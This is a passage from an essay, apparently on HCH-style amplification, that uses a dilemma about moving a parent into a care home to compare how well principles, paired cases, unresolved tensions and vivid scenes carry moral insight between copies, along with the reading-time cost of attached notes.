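> Two families each promised a parent never to use a care home. Both parents now need nursing day and night, and both end up living contentedly in the same good home. In the first family, the children tell their parent that they can't cope, and they all visit homes before anyone chooses one. In the second, the children choose the home and pack a suitcase before telling their parent. Both families broke the promise, but I think only the second wronged the parent, and our plan is like the second family's.

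The node might also report a tension it has not resolved, with instructions for recreating it:

> I can't explain this yet. The plan covers the nursing, and I could live with breaking the promise, but something still seems wrong. Imagine the evening when the parent sees the suitcase. My unease goes away if they packed it themselves, but stays if the home is better or if nobody ever made a promise. So the problem seems to be leaving the parent out, but I don't know why that matters. Is it because they might refuse, because they know things about their life that we don't, or because it is their life whatever they would say? A case that separates these reasons would help.

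Or it might write a scene:

> On the first night, the corridor smells of disinfectant and boiled cabbage, and a television is on in an empty lounge. Someone has written your parent's name on a strip of tape on the door. At two in the morning they wake in the dark, don't know the room and call for you, and a stranger comes. They call again. You promised them this would never happen, and you will hear that voice for the rest of your life. Do not arrange the move.

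A reader of any of these messages would probably hold off arranging the move, so three new cases are needed to show which message conveyed the insight. The verdicts below are invented and stand for what the person would conclude about each case after long reflection.

1. The parent has advanced dementia and can't follow the question. The family may go ahead, but it should choose the home by what the parent used to want and how they react now, not by what suits everyone else.
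2. The family asks, and the parent answers, "Whatever is easiest for you," as they have all their life. The family doesn't yet know what the parent wants and should ask again about particular things.
3. A couple accept a job abroad and then tell their fourteen-year-old. They may take the job even if the child objects, but they should have talked to the child before they accepted.

| Message | Parent with dementia | "Whatever is easiest" | Job abroad |
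|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | Impossible to follow; no hint of what to do instead | Wrongly satisfied | Right |
| Pair of cases | Partly right: include the parent in visits | Probably right | Right, if the reader sees the likeness |
| Unresolved tension | Right, with enough time | Right, with enough time | Right, with enough time |
| Scene | Wrong: never move them | Wrong: refuse on the parent's behalf | No help, or wrong |

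These are predictions about what a reader could infer, not results. With the principle, the reader can condemn the couple at once, because their decision will change how the child lives and they asked too late. But the family in the second case asked when the answer could have changed what happened, so a reader who follows the principle's wording literally will approve. A copy may still remember how the parent always gives in, but it would then be relying on knowledge that a copy without the message also has.

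A reader can't follow the pair of examples just by satisfying their wording. In the first family, everyone visited homes together, which is much more than saying a polite sentence in the kitchen. The visits also suggest a way to include a parent with dementia, who can still brighten or shrink back on entering a room. Both parents end up content, so the reader can also infer that a good outcome doesn't excuse leaving someone out. The pair is weakest in the case of the job abroad, which has no parent, promise or suitcase to remind the reader of the two families.

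The unresolved message gives the reader three possible reasons to try on each case. A parent with dementia can't refuse and can't tell the family what they know, but it is still their life, and their old habits are still evidence of what they would want. If imagining the move still makes the reader uneasy, the first reason can't be the only one. The agreeable parent won't refuse either, but may know things that nobody has asked about. The child can refuse and be overruled, so the point of asking can't just be to get permission. A patient reader could end up understanding more than the writer did. Much of that understanding would come from the reader's own thinking, so a fair test would give a copy without the message the same amount of time. A hurried reader might see only that the writer had reached no conclusion.

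Judging by these cases, the best choice depends on whether the writer can name the feature. A node that can name it should combine the principle and the pair. The pair followed by the last sentence of the principle comes to 631 characters, so both fit. A node that can't name it yet should report its tension and the changes that make the feeling come and go, rather than make up a principle.

### Checking a vivid message

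The scene of the first night is sincere and plausible, but it misleads because it links the unease to care homes and the promise instead of to how the family is deciding. Its reader would think it even worse to move a parent with dementia, who is more likely to wake up confused. The reader would also suspect that the parent who says "whatever is easiest" is hiding their dread, and might turn down the home without asking anything more, so the family would again be deciding without the parent.

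A reader can find the problem by keeping the scene and changing the facts around it. Suppose the parent visited five homes and chose this one. The corridor smells the same, and the parent may still wake at two in the morning and call out. The scene is just as upsetting, so it would count just as much against a home the parent had chosen. If the reader remembers a friend's mother who picked her own home and did well there, it has a case the writer didn't mention, and it can't accept the verdict that the scene implies for that case.

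It helps to choose such cases deliberately. Suppose the correct reading and the misleading one give different verdicts in one case out of ten. The two readings would agree on all of three randomly picked cases about 73% of the time (0.9³), and it would take 29 cases to have a 95% chance of including at least one where they differ. A single case in which the parent chose the home and the first night is still lonely is enough to separate them.

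The message may have affected the reader's reactions to the test cases, though. The tree could give the cases to a copy that hasn't read it, but that copy also lacks any insight the message contains, so its disagreement doesn't prove the message wrong. A better test is to show that copy two cases that differ only in the supposed wrong. If both parents chose their home and one had a terrible first night, the copy will pity that parent but probably won't think the family wronged them. If one family asked their parent and the other didn't, it will probably see a wrong.

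The evening with the suitcase is vivid too, so vividness isn't the fault here. The difference is that the writer of that message also reported which changes to the scene make the unease go away, so the reader can try them and compare. A node could therefore require every scene to come with at least one such change. This would guard against honest mistakes, but much less against text designed to persuade.

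### What pointers add, and what they cost

With pointers, the node could attach its notes on the changes it tried or the exact words of a letter from the parent. It could also attach the full description of the family's plan, so that a reader of the vivid scene can look up who has told the parent what. As in Liu's games, the full record may contain observations that nobody has yet recognised as important.

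Longer messages take more time to read. In a 2019 review, the psychologist Marc Brysbaert estimated that adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed, a message of 650 characters, or about 110 words, takes less than half a minute to read. A copy with fifteen minutes could read about 3,600 words if it didn't stop to think, and it would need about two hours to read a day's notes of 30,000 words.

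Suppose the node attaches ten notes of 1,000 words each, which take about 4.2 minutes apiece to read, and one of them is useful for the reader's new case. A reader who can't tell them apart will open 5.5 notes on average, and spend about 23 minutes, before it has found and read the useful one. With good labels, it can go straight to the right note and have more than ten minutes left to think.

"Open this if the parent can't answer for themselves" is a better label than "Notes, part 4" or "Important thoughts about autonomy", because the reader can match it to the case in front of it. The writer has to foresee the kind of case, but needn't foresee the case itself or know the answer. However, ten labels of that length would use more than 500 characters, which would leave no room for the pair of families.

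In strong HCH, a pointer can also lead to the writer, and asking a question may take less time than reading a long note. In the experiment by Chopra and colleagues, teachers and students could talk for as long as they liked, and 1,751 of their 2,763 messages about the species came in the exchange that followed the teacher's unprompted explanation. A copy with the case of the agreeable parent could ask, "Would it still bother you if they had said yes?" Reading even the longest reply would take the copy about half a minute, and the writer would also have to think about the case, perhaps for the first time.
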